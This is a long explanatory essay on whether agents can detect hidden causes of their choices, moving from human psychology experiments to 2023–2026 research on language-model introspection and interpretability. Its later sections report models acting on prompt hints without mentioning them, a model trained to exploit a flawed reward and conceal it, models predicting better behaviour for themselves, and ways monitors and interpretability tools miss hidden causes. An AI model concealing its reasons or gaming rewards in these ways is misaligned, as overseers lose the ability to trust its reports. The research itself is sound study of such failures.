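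On this account, people really were comparing quality, as they said, and position mattered only because it set the order of comparison. The interviewer never asked whether they had compared the pairs in sequence, which would have been necessary to show that they were unaware of how they decided. Newell and Shanks compare the study to one in which a woman sees an apartment each day from Monday to Thursday and takes the last. It would be odd to say that the day being Thursday unconsciously influenced her.

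This is a good objection to the claim that the shoppers had no idea how they were choosing. But the proposed rule can't explain every choice, since anyone who followed it exactly would have chosen the rightmost pair, and only 21 of the 52 did. Some people may have imagined small differences in quality, or followed another rule.

The objection also doesn't show that the shoppers noticed everything that affected their choices. If the same woman had seen the apartments in the opposite order, she might have taken a different one. The order would then have affected her choice, and if she didn't realise this, it was a hidden cause. The same is true of position, even if it affected the shoppers' choices only through honest comparisons of quality. Newell and Shanks ask whether people know the considerations on which they decide. Ruth made the much larger claim that nothing else had influenced her.

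They do identify a kind of influence that people can't fairly be expected to report. Someone who orders spinach because she thinks it is healthy may have forgotten that her mother told her so, but she still knows why she ordered it. Her mother's advice is part of the history of her reasons, like the bad nights behind Ruth's worry, whereas the order of the stockings affected people while they were choosing.

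*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related argument that sceptics have confused introspecting a process of decision with introspecting its causes, and have treated reasoning and looking back as introspection. If that is right, the stockings experiment is poor evidence that people can't observe themselves deciding, but this wouldn't help Ruth rule out a hidden cause.

Newell and Shanks also set out four requirements for a fair test of awareness:

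- The answers should not depend on irrelevant pressures, such as a wish to please the experimenter.
- The questions should be about what actually drove the decision.
- The researcher should ask during the decision, if asking won't disturb it, or as soon as possible afterwards.
- People should get the same reminders when they report as they had when they chose.

The requirement to ask promptly fits an influential 1980 reply to Nisbett and Wilson by K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, whose work Newell and Shanks cite. They argued that people can report quite accurately on what they are attending to during a task, especially if they think aloud. People who have to explain themselves later may forget what they were attending to and fill the gap with an inference. Ruth therefore has more reason to trust a remark such as "I was thinking about last night" than a theory she produces when her friend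 presses her. But this doesn't help her detect an influence that she never attended to.

The choice of stockings was also unusual because there was no good reason to prefer any pair, so almost any feature people mentioned was bound to be a poor explanation. This doesn't show that they would do as badly when they had a real reason. Ruth had one, and perhaps she noticed it because it was there. But noticing it doesn't tell us whether she would also notice a cause that was not a reason.

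Sher and Winkielman (2014) accept that studies of unconscious influence are only as good as their measures of awareness, but they think Newell and Shanks understate the evidence. Findings on how an object's position affects choice vary. According to Nakajima and colleagues, several studies found that people prefer the middle, and one found a preference for the right only when people were in a hurry. In *The role of the position effect in theory and simulation*, Kuehberger, Kogler and colleagues tested whether people prefer the rightmost of equally good objects. Nakajima and colleagues describe the results as mixed.

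Nakajima and two other colleagues had found one possible explanation in 2009. They put a cuff on one of each participant's arms, supposedly to monitor blood pressure, which led people to use a particular hand without being told to. Participants then picked products in a mock shop, where each shelf held four identical items. Those who used the right hand took the rightmost item 62 percent of the time, and those who used the left took the leftmost 63 percent of the time. They thought the study was about how their bodily state related to their choices. The experiment shows that an irrelevant detail can strongly influence a choice between identical items, though shoppers who only had to say which stockings were best may have had other reasons for favouring the right.

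### Explaining a choice one didn't make

Most of these studies can show that some people in a group must be wrong, but not which ones. Researchers at Lund University in Sweden found a way to identify the individuals who were wrong. Hall, Johansson and colleagues say in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006) that they designed their method because nobody was continuing Nisbett and Wilson's research, even though many people cited it.

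Johansson, Hall and colleagues introduced a method for secretly swapping a person's choice in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005). An experimenter held up two photographs of women's faces, and the participant pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter laid the photographs face down, slid one across the table, and asked the participant to pick it up and explain their choice. In 3 of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to give the participant the photograph they had rejected.

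The researchers analysed 354 of these swaps, three for each of 118 people. Participants noticed only 46 (13 percent) at the time. Some people had two seconds to choose, some five, and some as long as they liked, and some saw less similar pairs of faces than others. Even with unlimited time and quite different faces, people noticed no more than 27 percent of the swaps. When the researchers also counted swaps that people identified afterwards, including doubtful cases, the overall figure rose to 26 percent.

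People explained the choices they hadn't made as confidently and in as much detail as their real ones. Some explanations were certainly confabulations, which are sincere accounts given without access to what caused the choice. For example, a man who had chosen a blonde woman but was handed a photo of a dark-haired one might say he chose her for her dark hair. Other people described the original face by mistake, saying they had picked a woman because she smiled when the woman in the photo they were holding looked solemn. Many explanations were too general to match to either face.

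The experiment does not directly measure how often people notice causes of their choices. The swap came after the choice, so it could not have caused it. A participant could have known exactly why he preferred one woman and then forgotten what she looked like. He may also have thought the question was asking what he liked about the face in the photo he was holding. So it would be a mistake to use 13 percent as Ruth's detection rate in the formula.

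But the study does show that people can give a fluent, confident explanation that has nothing to do with why they chose. So the fluency and confidence of Ruth's answer to her friend aren't evidence that she had access to the causes of her order.

In interviews afterwards, the researchers tested something very like the completeness assumption. They asked people who had shown no suspicion to imagine an experiment in which someone secretly swapped the faces, and whether they would notice. Of those who had missed every swap, 84 percent thought that they would. Their confidence was misplaced, as Robert Moore's would be if he turned out to have an older brother, and most of them found this out within minutes.

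These rates depended heavily on how the researchers asked. If they had stopped after asking what people thought of the experiment, they would have recorded only one swap recognised afterwards. They also say that most people would undoubtedly have spotted the swaps if they had been asked to look for them. In an earlier version on a computer, people chose between abstract patterns that changed places while they moved the cursor, and they detected 19 percent of the swaps. With women's faces, they detected 32 percent. Detecting one swap tends to make people suspicious, so the researchers also counted only the swaps up to each person's first detection, which reduced the rate for faces from 32 to 20 percent.

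People can also make the opposite mistake. *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) reports that people who reached the outcome they wanted through an incorrect movement rejected that outcome, often with great confidence. A sense that something has gone wrong with a choice can therefore mislead people, just as its absence can.

### What guided questioning adds

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that their studies didn't show that people could never report accurately on how they made a choice. They suggested that interrupting people mid-decision or coaching them in introspection might produce accurate reports, but they doubted that such artificial methods would reveal much about daily life.

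In *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?* (2013), the French researcher Claire Petitmengin and her colleagues repeated the experiment with the swapped faces, but for some of the choices a trained interviewer helped participants recall the experience of choosing. Such interviewers ask what the person looked at, what came next and how it seemed, but avoid asking why. They also return to any moment the person has passed over too quickly. Participants detected the swap 80 percent of the time with this help, compared with about a third of the time without it.

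This large difference is strong evidence that people can find out more about their choices than their first answers show. If Ruth's friend patiently asked what she had noticed at the counter, Ruth might remember hearing the friend order and feeling a slight pull towards tea.

The study gives weaker support for the conclusion that people can learn the *causes* of their choices. A participant who reviews a choice in detail will probably remember the chosen face better, and that alone would help him spot the wrong one. He might still be mistaken about why he liked the face he chose. To test his knowledge of the causes, the interviewer would need to ask the same questions after introducing something that shifted the choice, such as a cuff on one arm or a word pair learned an hour before. She would also have to check whether the questions produced more false alarms, since people who search patiently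 for influences may report some that were never there.

Even with an expert's help, people missed 20 percent of the swaps. If Ruth noticed causes as often as they noticed swaps, failing to find any would be much more informative than the answer she gave at the café, but it wouldn't prove that her choice had no hidden causes.

### How well people know what they weigh

Most choices involve several considerations, and people can be right that something mattered but wrong about how much. The psychologist Adam Morris and his colleagues studied this in *Introspective Access to Value-Based Multi-Attribute Choice Processes* (2025). People made many choices between options that differed in several features. The researchers estimated from these choices how much weight each person had given to each feature, and compared the estimates with the weights the person reported.

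Suppose, for example, that Ruth has to choose one flat from each of dozens of pairs. When one flat is ten minutes nearer to work, she takes it if it costs less than £100 a month extra and refuses it if it costs more. Her choices then show that saving ten minutes is worth about £100 a month to her. If she says that she hardly thought about the journey, she is wrong about her own weights. In practice people are less consistent, so the researchers have to find the weights that best fit their choices.

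Morris and his colleagues found that people's reports matched the estimated weights fairly well on average, much better than one would expect from the stocking experiment. The kind of cause probably explains much of the difference. Nobody in the shop thought of position as a feature of the stockings, but people examine and compare rent and distance as they choose, so Ericsson and Simon would expect them to report on those features quite accurately.

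Some of this accuracy may come from memory rather than from observing a decision. Ruth may have known for years that she hates commuting, or she may remember her last twenty choices and notice the pattern, as her friend could have done by watching her. Newell and Shanks report that, in studies since 1977, people have predicted their own responses better than observers could. This counts against the claim that people know no more than outsiders do, but the advantage may come from knowing their own history rather than from introspecting the causes of a choice.

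Participants in these studies also divide weight among features on a list. Ruth could report exactly the right weights for rent, distance and size even if the order in which the flats appeared also swayed her. Her answers would be accurate but would leave out a hidden cause. The researchers could miss it too, because they can't detect the effect of order with a model that doesn't include it.

### A magnetic pulse and a choice of hand

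The causes in all these studies reached people through their senses. In *Focal Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation and Response Bias in a Forced-Choice Task* (1992), Joaquim Brasil-Neto and colleagues describe trying to influence a choice by acting directly on the brain. They held a coil against the heads of a small group of healthy adults. The coil clicked as it produced a brief magnetic pulse, which made nerve cells near the surface of the brain fire. At the click, each person had to decide whether to extend the right or the left index finger.

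When the pulse reached the motor area, which controls movement, people more often chose the hand on the opposite side of the body, which that side of the brain controls. The bias appeared mainly when people responded within about a fifth of a second and disappeared when they took longer. Pulses further forward in the brain had no such effect, so the click or the feeling of the coil probably did not cause the bias.

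The experiment is well known because people reportedly went on feeling that they were freely choosing which finger to move. In this respect, they closely resemble Leibniz's magnetic needle. But in *The Illusion of Conscious Will* (2002), the psychologist Daniel Wegner pointed out that the study gives little detail about how the researchers assessed this feeling. We therefore can't say how many people noticed an influence, or what they would have said if asked about it directly.

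The bias has not proved reliable. Ammon and Gandevia had reported a similar effect in 1990, but in 2003 Sohn, Kaelin-Lang and Hallett could not reproduce it, although Hallett had also worked on the 1992 study. In 2010, Oliveira and colleagues found that a pulse to another region, the left posterior parietal cortex, made people more likely to use the left hand for targets they might have reached for with either hand. So magnetic pulses seem to sometimes bias which hand people use, but the 1992 study is weak evidence about what people experience when this happens.

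The restriction to fast responses also matters, because someone who moves a finger within a fifth of a second of a click has hardly any time to deliberate. The pulse may simply have made one hand readier to move. Ruth, by contrast, thought about her sleep before she ordered. A pulse might still have affected her, but this experiment gives no reason to think so.

### A signal that comes before the decision

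In the best-known brain experiment on free will, published in 1983, the American physiologist Benjamin Libet and his colleagues recorded brain activity without trying to influence people's choices. They asked people to flex a wrist or finger whenever they felt like it while watching a spot move round a clock face. Afterwards people reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. On average, they put this about a fifth of a second before the movement. But electrodes on the scalp recorded a slow build-up of activity, called the readiness potential, that began more than half a second before the movement. Many readers concluded that the brain decides to move before the person is aware of the decision.

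The conclusion assumes that the build-up begins when the brain decides. In 2012 Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene suggested instead that brain activity constantly drifts up and down at random, and that when people have no particular reason to move at one moment rather than another, they move when the activity happens to cross a threshold.

Researchers detect the readiness potential by aligning many recordings at the moment of movement and averaging the activity before it. On Schurger's account, each recording ends with activity high enough to cross the threshold, so the average is bound to rise towards the end. Similarly, if we averaged the height of the sea over the seconds before each wave broke over a harbour wall, the average would rise, even though nothing several seconds earlier had determined that the wave would break over the wall.

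If Schurger's model is right, the decision may come close to the moment when people say they make it, and the recordings are no longer evidence of an early unconscious decision. But people would still not notice the random drift that helped determine when they moved. Other models may also fit the recordings. An experimenter who only records a signal can't tell whether it is a cause, a side effect, or a result of how she averaged the data. To find out, she would have to change the signal and see whether the movement changed. Experiments that plant a cause allow this kind of test.

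### From the laboratory to the café

People were bad at identifying what influenced their choices in the stocking and word-pair experiments, but fairly good at reporting how they weighed the features in front of them. Human introspection therefore has no single detection rate, because detection depends on whether people attended to the cause, whether they thought that kind of thing could affect a choice, and how soon and how carefully researchers asked.

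The published studies are also not a fair sample of the causes that move people. Nisbett and Wilson say they chose situations mostly because they expected people to be wrong about them. They add that they were poor at predicting which influences would have an effect, so this bias may not have mattered much. But researchers who want to show that people miss causes will tend to choose causes that are easy to miss. Studies of reported weights are biased the other way, because the researchers show people the relevant features and ask about each one. An average over all these experiments would mainly reflect which experiments psychologists choose to run.

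Ruth should probably pay most attention to the research on other people's influence. Nisbett and Wilson describe experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which people were less likely to help someone in distress when others were present. When Latané and Darley asked participants "subtly, directly, tactfully, bluntly" whether the other people had affected them, participants persistently denied it. Ordering a drink is much less serious than ignoring what sounds like a seizure, so Ruth has less to be ashamed of and may be readier to admit that she followed her friend. But with so little at stake, she may not have thought about it at all.

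To learn how often Ruth notices this influence, her friend would have to run the café experiment on her. The friend could flip a coin to choose her own order on a few dozen afternoons, record what Ruth orders, and ask Ruth each time what affected her choice. Ruth could not know about the plan, because she would then watch for the influence, and the measured rate would no longer apply to ordinary afternoons with her friend.

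## Language models asked about causes planted in them, 2023–2026

Ruth's friend can test her only one afternoon at a time and has to keep the plan secret. Researchers face neither limit with a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They can ask it the same question thousands of times, with and without a planted cause, and it starts each trial with no memory of the others. They can also plant a cause inside the program by changing the numbers it calculates with.

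A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and recalculates these lists in dozens of successive layers. It then uses the result to choose the next token.

A model's self-report is whatever it writes about its own states, reasons or behaviour. Suppose a café's model recommends tea at half past four and, when asked why, writes that coffee so late might keep the customer awake. This explanation could be true even if the model has no access to the process that produced the recommendation. It has learned from human writing that people avoid coffee late in the day, so it could explain anyone's choice of tea the same way. If it wrote out its reasoning first, it can reread that. Or its developers may have trained it to give this explanation. None of these would be introspection, since an outsider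 could make the same guess or read the same reasoning, and a model that repeats a trained answer isn't finding anything out.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

The simplest place to plant a cause is the prompt, the text that a model receives. Researchers ask a model the same question with and without a hint in the prompt, then compare its answers. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, so researchers can check whether a model that followed the hint mentioned it.

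Turpin and colleagues published such experiments in 2023, and Chen and colleagues in 2025. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) summarise the finding that models act on the hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. They also cite Lanham and colleagues, who in 2023 cut the reasoning short or put errors into it and found that the answer often stayed the same, so in those cases it didn't depend on the written steps.

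Unlike the shoppers who chose stockings for Nisbett and Wilson, a model can answer the same question with and without a planted cause, such as a hint. If the model always gives its most probable answer, chance plays no part, and any change in the answer is due to the hint. Suppose a hint changes 40 out of 100 answers and the model's reasoning mentions it in 10 of those 40. The detection rate is 25 percent, and the researchers know which 30 explanations left out a cause.

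A model that leaves a hint out of its chain of thought hasn't denied the hint's influence, whereas the shoppers denied that position mattered when the interviewer asked them directly. A chain of thought only sets out steps towards an answer, and the model might admit the influence if somebody asked. Šekrst and Geld point out that a chain of thought is evaluated by the answer it leads to, not by whether it truly describes how the model got there. So an omission could mean that the model had no access to the hint's influence, or only that nothing in its training led it to mention that influence.

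### Descriptions that would fit any model

Admitting the hint's influence wouldn't prove that a model has access to the causes of its answer either. The model can read the hint in its prompt and guess that hints sway answers, much as Ruth's friend could guess that Ruth follows her lead. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tried to separate such guesses from self-knowledge by asking models to predict their own behaviour, then asking the same questions about AI systems in general.

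Researchers used nine tests of behaviour and twelve versions of models from six developers. In one test, a model answers an exam question correctly, the user objects, and the researchers record whether the model abandons its answer. They calculate how often this happens in each exam subject and ask the model to predict those rates. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, wrongly predicted a rate of 0 percent for every subject.

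The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured rates across the nine tests. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match, and 0 would mean the predictions didn't indicate which situations were riskier.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| Model asked about itself, given only a description | 0.04 |
| Model asked about AI agents in general, given only a description | 0.16 |
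| Model asked about itself, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Model asked about AI agents in general, shown the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Average of what other models predicted about themselves, shown the exact test questions | 0.35 |
| Average of how other models actually behaved | 0.53 |

Seeing the test questions improved predictions of a model's behaviour, but asking the model itself rather than other models did not. The average of the other models' predictions was more accurate than the model's own, though this comparison is a little unfair because averaging forecasts usually improves them. Blandfort and Pawar found stronger evidence in the correlations: each model's predictions matched its own behaviour (0.27) almost as closely as they matched other models' behaviour (0.25). They conclude that models have a theory of how AI assistants behave, but not much knowledge of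 themselves in particular.

Asking about the model itself had one clear effect, which appeared on tests where a high rate is harmful. Models given only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Kant suspected people of a similar bias in their own favour. But Blandfort and Pawar can't fully tell whether the models lack the knowledge or misreport it.

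The study does not rule out self-knowledge. On the tests of ability, the models found the same subjects hard, so each had almost nothing distinctive to know about itself, though on other tests they differed a great deal. The models' predictions after seeing the questions also contained a little information that other models' behaviour did not. The most advanced models were no better at describing themselves than the smaller ones, but the margin of error was wide enough to hide a modest improvement. Predicting how often one will do something is also different from reporting what caused a particular choice. Ruth, for example, could know exactly how often she orders tea and still be wrong about why she orders it.

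General knowledge can also explain success in tests that seem to be about a model's hidden states. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues. Ji-An's team had used measurements of a model's hidden states to sort sentences into two groups, shown the model some examples, and asked it to sort more sentences the same way. The model did well, which seemed to show that it was consulting its own states. But the sentences described right and wrong actions, and the groups largely followed that difference, so the model could have sorted them by meaning. When Singh and colleagues changed the measurement so that the groups no longer matched the meaning, the model did little better than it would have by always naming the larger group.

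An experiment on beliefs had the same weakness. Models had to predict how strongly they held to a fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, when a text contradicted it by naming Rome. Llama 3-70B chose the correct level, out of three, 46 percent of the time. A simple classifier was right 50 percent of the time, using only the model's initial representations of words like "France" and "Rome" and no information about the conflict. The model may have had some access to its own states, but it could have scored this well without any.

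### Preferences that nobody could guess

In 2025 Plunkett and colleagues dealt with general knowledge by training models to have preferences that they had drawn at random. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, use the same method:

1. They pair each of 100 characters with something to choose, such as Gregor Samsa and washing machines. For each pair they draw five random weights, from −100 to 100, for attributes such as noise and price.
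2. They train a model on choices between two options, marking as correct whichever has the higher weighted total. The model never sees the weights.
3. They estimate from the model's later choices how much weight it actually gives to each attribute.
4. In a separate conversation, they ask the model how heavily it weighted each attribute.

Suppose that Gregor's weights are −80 for noise and 40 for capacity, and ignore the other three attributes. Each attribute runs from 0 to 1. Machine A has a noise level of 0.25 and a capacity of 0.5, so its total is −20 + 20 = 0. Machine B has a noise level of 0.75 and a capacity of 1, so its total is −60 + 40 = −20. Gregor should choose A. Another character might have a positive weight for noise and prefer the louder machine, which common sense would not suggest.

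The researchers compared an earlier and a later version of a model from the same training run. The model had 32 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

| Version of the model | Correlation between actual and intended weights | Correlation between reported and actual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Later | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The earlier version had already learned the preferences quite well but could hardly report them. The later version reported them accurately without being trained to.

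Even before this training, all but the smallest of the five models Atkinson and colleagues compared reported their weights better than chance. The researchers suspect that the models were using common sense both to choose and to explain their choices. As the models learned the random preferences, their reports became less accurate, and only the largest model's reports began to improve again. The reports of two smaller models ended up negatively correlated with their weights, which is worse than random guessing. The researchers can't explain this. A model from another family learned to report accurately without the delay, so the delay may not be general.

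The models had to give a weight to every attribute, so none of them could answer that nothing had influenced it. Still, the earlier version was in much the same position that Ruth may be in. Someone else had planted the preferences that guided its choices, and it described them with little accuracy.

As with people's reported weights, even a perfect report would leave out any influence that wasn't on the list. The model also reports on a character in a new conversation, so it may be recalling a stored fact about how it tends to choose rather than observing a choice. Singh and colleagues note that Plunkett and colleagues recognised this possibility.

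### Whether a choice and its explanation share a cause

An accurate report might have nothing to do with the process it describes. Ruth could be right that she dislikes long journeys even if she is only repeating what her mother always says about her. Atkinson and colleagues call a report *grounded* if it arises from the process it describes, and they devised a test for this.

The researchers trained 32 pairs of adapters, small sets of extra parameters attached to the 32-billion-parameter model. Both adapters in a pair learned the same new character's preferences, one on the earlier version of the model and the other on the later version. Each version made good choices with its adapter, but only the later version gave accurate reports. The researchers then estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to the choices and how much to the reports. They compared the two patterns using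 a similarity score, which is 1 if the patterns match perfectly and 0 if they have nothing in common.

The average was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. In the accurate reporters, both the reports and the choices depended most on layer 38 of the model's 64 layers. In the inaccurate ones, the reports still depended most on layer 38, but the choices depended most on layer 49. The researchers suggest that the model can report a preference only if it stores the preference early enough for the mechanisms it already has for putting things into words. In a smaller model with 40 layers, training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers produced markedly more accurate reports than training later layers too.

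Similarity scores only estimate what causes what, so the study also tested this by intervention. It kept the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task, switched off the rest, and tried the adapter on the other task. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the inaccurate ones to recover the same share of their usual behaviour. This is good evidence that their reports and choices depended on some of the same parts.

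Researchers can use the test without knowing whether the report is true, or even understanding it. But the scores of the two groups overlap, so the test can tell groups apart more reliably than individuals. Atkinson and colleagues add that a low score is not strong evidence against a report. They suggest that an accurate reporter with a low score might be a "correct confabulator". The test also can't reveal a cause that the report leaves out.

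### Adding a concept to the hidden state

To measure how often a model reports no influence when there was one, researchers need a cause they can switch on and off, and a model that is free to answer "none". Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes Claude, introduced a way to do this. He told Claude models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into their "mind", and in some trials he changed their hidden states by adding a pattern of numbers that represented a concept. According to Singh and colleagues, the models detected some of these changes and seldom reported one that hadn't happened.

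Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, turned this into a stricter test on three smaller models. To get the pattern for "bread", for instance, they would record a model's hidden state after the words "Tell me about bread" and subtract its average state for other words. They then showed the model ten labelled words and either added the pattern to the hidden state of one of them or left all ten alone. The text was identical either way, and the model had to give the label of the affected word or answer "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so a model couldn't infer the change from something odd it had already written.

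The last column below applies the formula from the stocking experiments, on the assumption that an injection was as likely as not beforehand.

| Model | Answered "none" despite an injection | Reported an injection when there was none | Found the right word | Probability of an injection after "none" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.7% | 10.6% | 54% | 0.30 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 25.3% | 37.2% | 44% | 0.29 |
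| Gemma-3-12B | 23.8% | 12.2% | 66% | 0.21 |

These models therefore gave the equivalent of Ruth's answer in about a quarter to two-fifths of the cases where it was false. LLaMA missed fewer injections than Qwen but raised many more false alarms, so its "none" is only about as good as Qwen's as evidence that nothing was injected. In about 30 percent of the trials with an injection, LLaMA reported one but chose the wrong word.

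The conditions were also favourable. The prompt warned the models that someone might interfere with them, whereas Ruth at the café gets no such warning. Zou and colleagues had also tested a large vocabulary and kept the 300 concepts that each model located best. This was a reasonable way to get enough successes to study, but it means the rates would probably be worse for an ordinary concept.

The models were much worse at detecting patterns that represented no concept. Zou and colleagues injected random patterns of the same size, three to six times that of the hidden state they changed. Qwen reported an injection in 3.4 percent of these trials and in 3.3 percent of trials with no injection. The other two models reported injections slightly less often with a random pattern than with no injection. For these patterns, an answer of "none" is therefore no evidence that nothing was injected. If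 Ruth claims only that she would notice any *strong* influence, she can't simply assume that strength makes an influence noticeable.

Zou and colleagues traced the reports to a few of the models' attention heads, components that carry information from one part of a text to another. In each model, a group of 32 "gate heads" affects whether the model reports an injection, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer help select the word. The researchers injected a concept but replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from a run without the injection. "None" answers rose from 38 to 82 percent in Qwen, from 25 to 61 percent in LLaMA and from 24 to 81 percent in Gemma. When the researchers injected nothing but gave the gate heads the outputs from a trial with an injection, the models often reported an injection anyway.

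Zou and colleagues could therefore steer part of an agent's check on itself, which Bayle had only imagined doing. A model would usually fail to detect an influence that both changed its answer and suppressed its gate heads.

These rates have a limitation similar to that of the results with swapped photographs. The models only had to decide whether and where an injection had occurred, so the study measures how often they detect a change in their hidden states, not how often they detect what caused them to make a choice. It also covers only three fairly small models, each tested with injections at a single layer and strength.

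### Noticing that something is odd

Singh and colleagues doubt that detecting an injection shows introspection in a strong sense. In Lindsey's trials, either the researcher had changed the model's hidden states or everything was normal, so a model could succeed by detecting that *something* was unusual. Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial, which they call "gaslighting", where the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept, but nobody changed its hidden states directly.

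Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern when they could answer only "injection" or "no injection", but they also reported injections in the gaslighting trials. When they could also answer that someone had manipulated the text, neither could reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart. Llama did about as well as chance and tended to report an injection, while Qwen tended to report that nothing had happened.

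Singh and colleagues argue that success in the original test doesn't establish that these models introspect. They don't conclude that the models lack introspection, and they think researchers could probably train models to tell the difference. They would want evidence that a model represents its own state *as* a state, and doesn't merely react to it. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a number exceeded a threshold could be right every time without monitoring itself in this sense.

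Zou and colleagues reply that detecting a change in one's own hidden states is a form of introspection, as long as the change causes the report and the model doesn't merely translate it straight into an answer. They also argue that a general detector of oddness should have reacted to their random patterns. This is a good objection to the idea that models respond to the size of a disturbance, but it doesn't fully answer Singh and colleagues, because a model might react to any concept that is suddenly prominent, whether it came from an injection or from the prompt. Zou and colleagues did swap some of the ten words for others, and the models rarely picked out the replacements, but an odd word in a list is a much milder intervention than an instruction to be obsessed with something.

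Part of this dispute is about what to call introspection. For Ruth's purposes, it matters more which states models can detect. Detection can be useful even if a model doesn't understand what it detects. But if models detect only unusual states, or only certain kinds of unusual state, then an answer of "none" tells us very little about everyday influences, such as a friend ordering tea or tea coming first on the board.

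### A question that disturbs the answer

When Ruth's friend asks why she ordered tea, the question may change the state Ruth then examines. Brentano worried that attending to an experience could alter it, and Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, measured something similar in eight language models.

They looked for patterns in the models' hidden states that separate happy from sad writing, interested from bored, focused from distracted, and impulsive from planning. They then held 100 conversations with each model. After each reply, they asked the model a question such as how happy it was from 0 to 9, and measured the patterns both before the question and as the model began to answer. They left these questions out of the continuing conversation so that earlier ratings couldn't affect later ones.

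The question typically shifted the measurements about three standard deviations from their values after an ordinary next message. A question about the length of the model's last reply shifted them just as far, so the shift wasn't caused by any attempt to look inward. Where ratings and measurements clearly rose and fell together, the state before the question accounted for only 2 percent of the variation in ratings, and the state after it accounted for about 14 percent.

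So the ratings reflected the state that followed the question more than the state the researchers had wanted to ask about. They also weren't very specific, since a rating followed the pattern it was supposed to describe more closely than it followed each of the other three in only 9 of 32 cases. The ratings measured mood-like patterns, not the causes of a choice, but they point to a difficulty for any account that a model gives afterwards, because a report can be sensitive to a present state and still be a poor record of an earlier one.

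### Reading the hidden states from outside

Researchers can record a model's hidden states as it works, so they don't have to rely on what it reports. In a 2025 experiment that Šekrst and Geld describe, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A pattern associated with Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced it with a pattern for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This tested their interpretation of the pattern, because the answer might not have changed to "Sacramento" if they had been wrong.

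This sort of inspection takes a lot of human work for each prompt. It also relies on a second model that imitates the first but has parts that are easier to read, so the patterns it finds are, strictly speaking, in the imitation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) developed a less laborious method called a natural language autoencoder. It has two parts, both adapted from copies of the model under study. One turns a hidden state into a few fragments of English, and the other tries to rebuild the hidden state from the English alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction.

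The method has found hidden causes. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes treated an English-speaking user as Russian, although nothing in the prompt suggested this. The descriptions pointed to this assumption, which led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated responses. In another test, researchers trained a model to exploit a flawed reward and hide that it was doing so. An automated investigator with access to such descriptions, but not to the training data, worked out what was wrong with the model.

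Šekrst and Geld accept that these descriptions are useful, but they argue that a successful reconstruction doesn't show that a description is a true explanation. They imagine a state described as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. If the words alone are enough to identify the state, a description with a false claim in place of the one about softening bad news could score just as well. An intervention like the one with Texas could show which claim is true.

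Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed individual claims about the text from the descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Removing a true claim worsened it more on average than removing a false one, so truth helps to some extent. But removing a false claim that was close to the subject of the text worsened it more than removing an unrelated false one. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that claims help the reconstruction by being close to the right state, and that truth helps only because true claims tend to be close. The test covered only claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it, and not claims about what the model was doing with the text.

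Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions contain invented details and that false claims about a model's processing are hard to catch. They advise readers to look for recurring themes and confirm them by other methods. Šekrst and Geld think this advice is sound where other methods exist. But people most want such a tool for cases like a concealed aim, where researchers can check the answer only if they planted the aim themselves.

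A description that mentions no hidden cause is even weaker evidence. The reconstructions recovered about 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the hidden states, and each autoencoder covered only one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. A hidden cause could lie in the variation that was not recovered or in another layer. Šekrst and Geld worry that regulators will clear a model because no incriminating description was found. Regulators would then be assuming that the description would have mentioned any such cause, which is the completeness assumption applied to an instrument.

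Interventions don't remove this difficulty. The experiment with Dallas showed that the Texas pattern contributed to the answer, but not that nothing else did.
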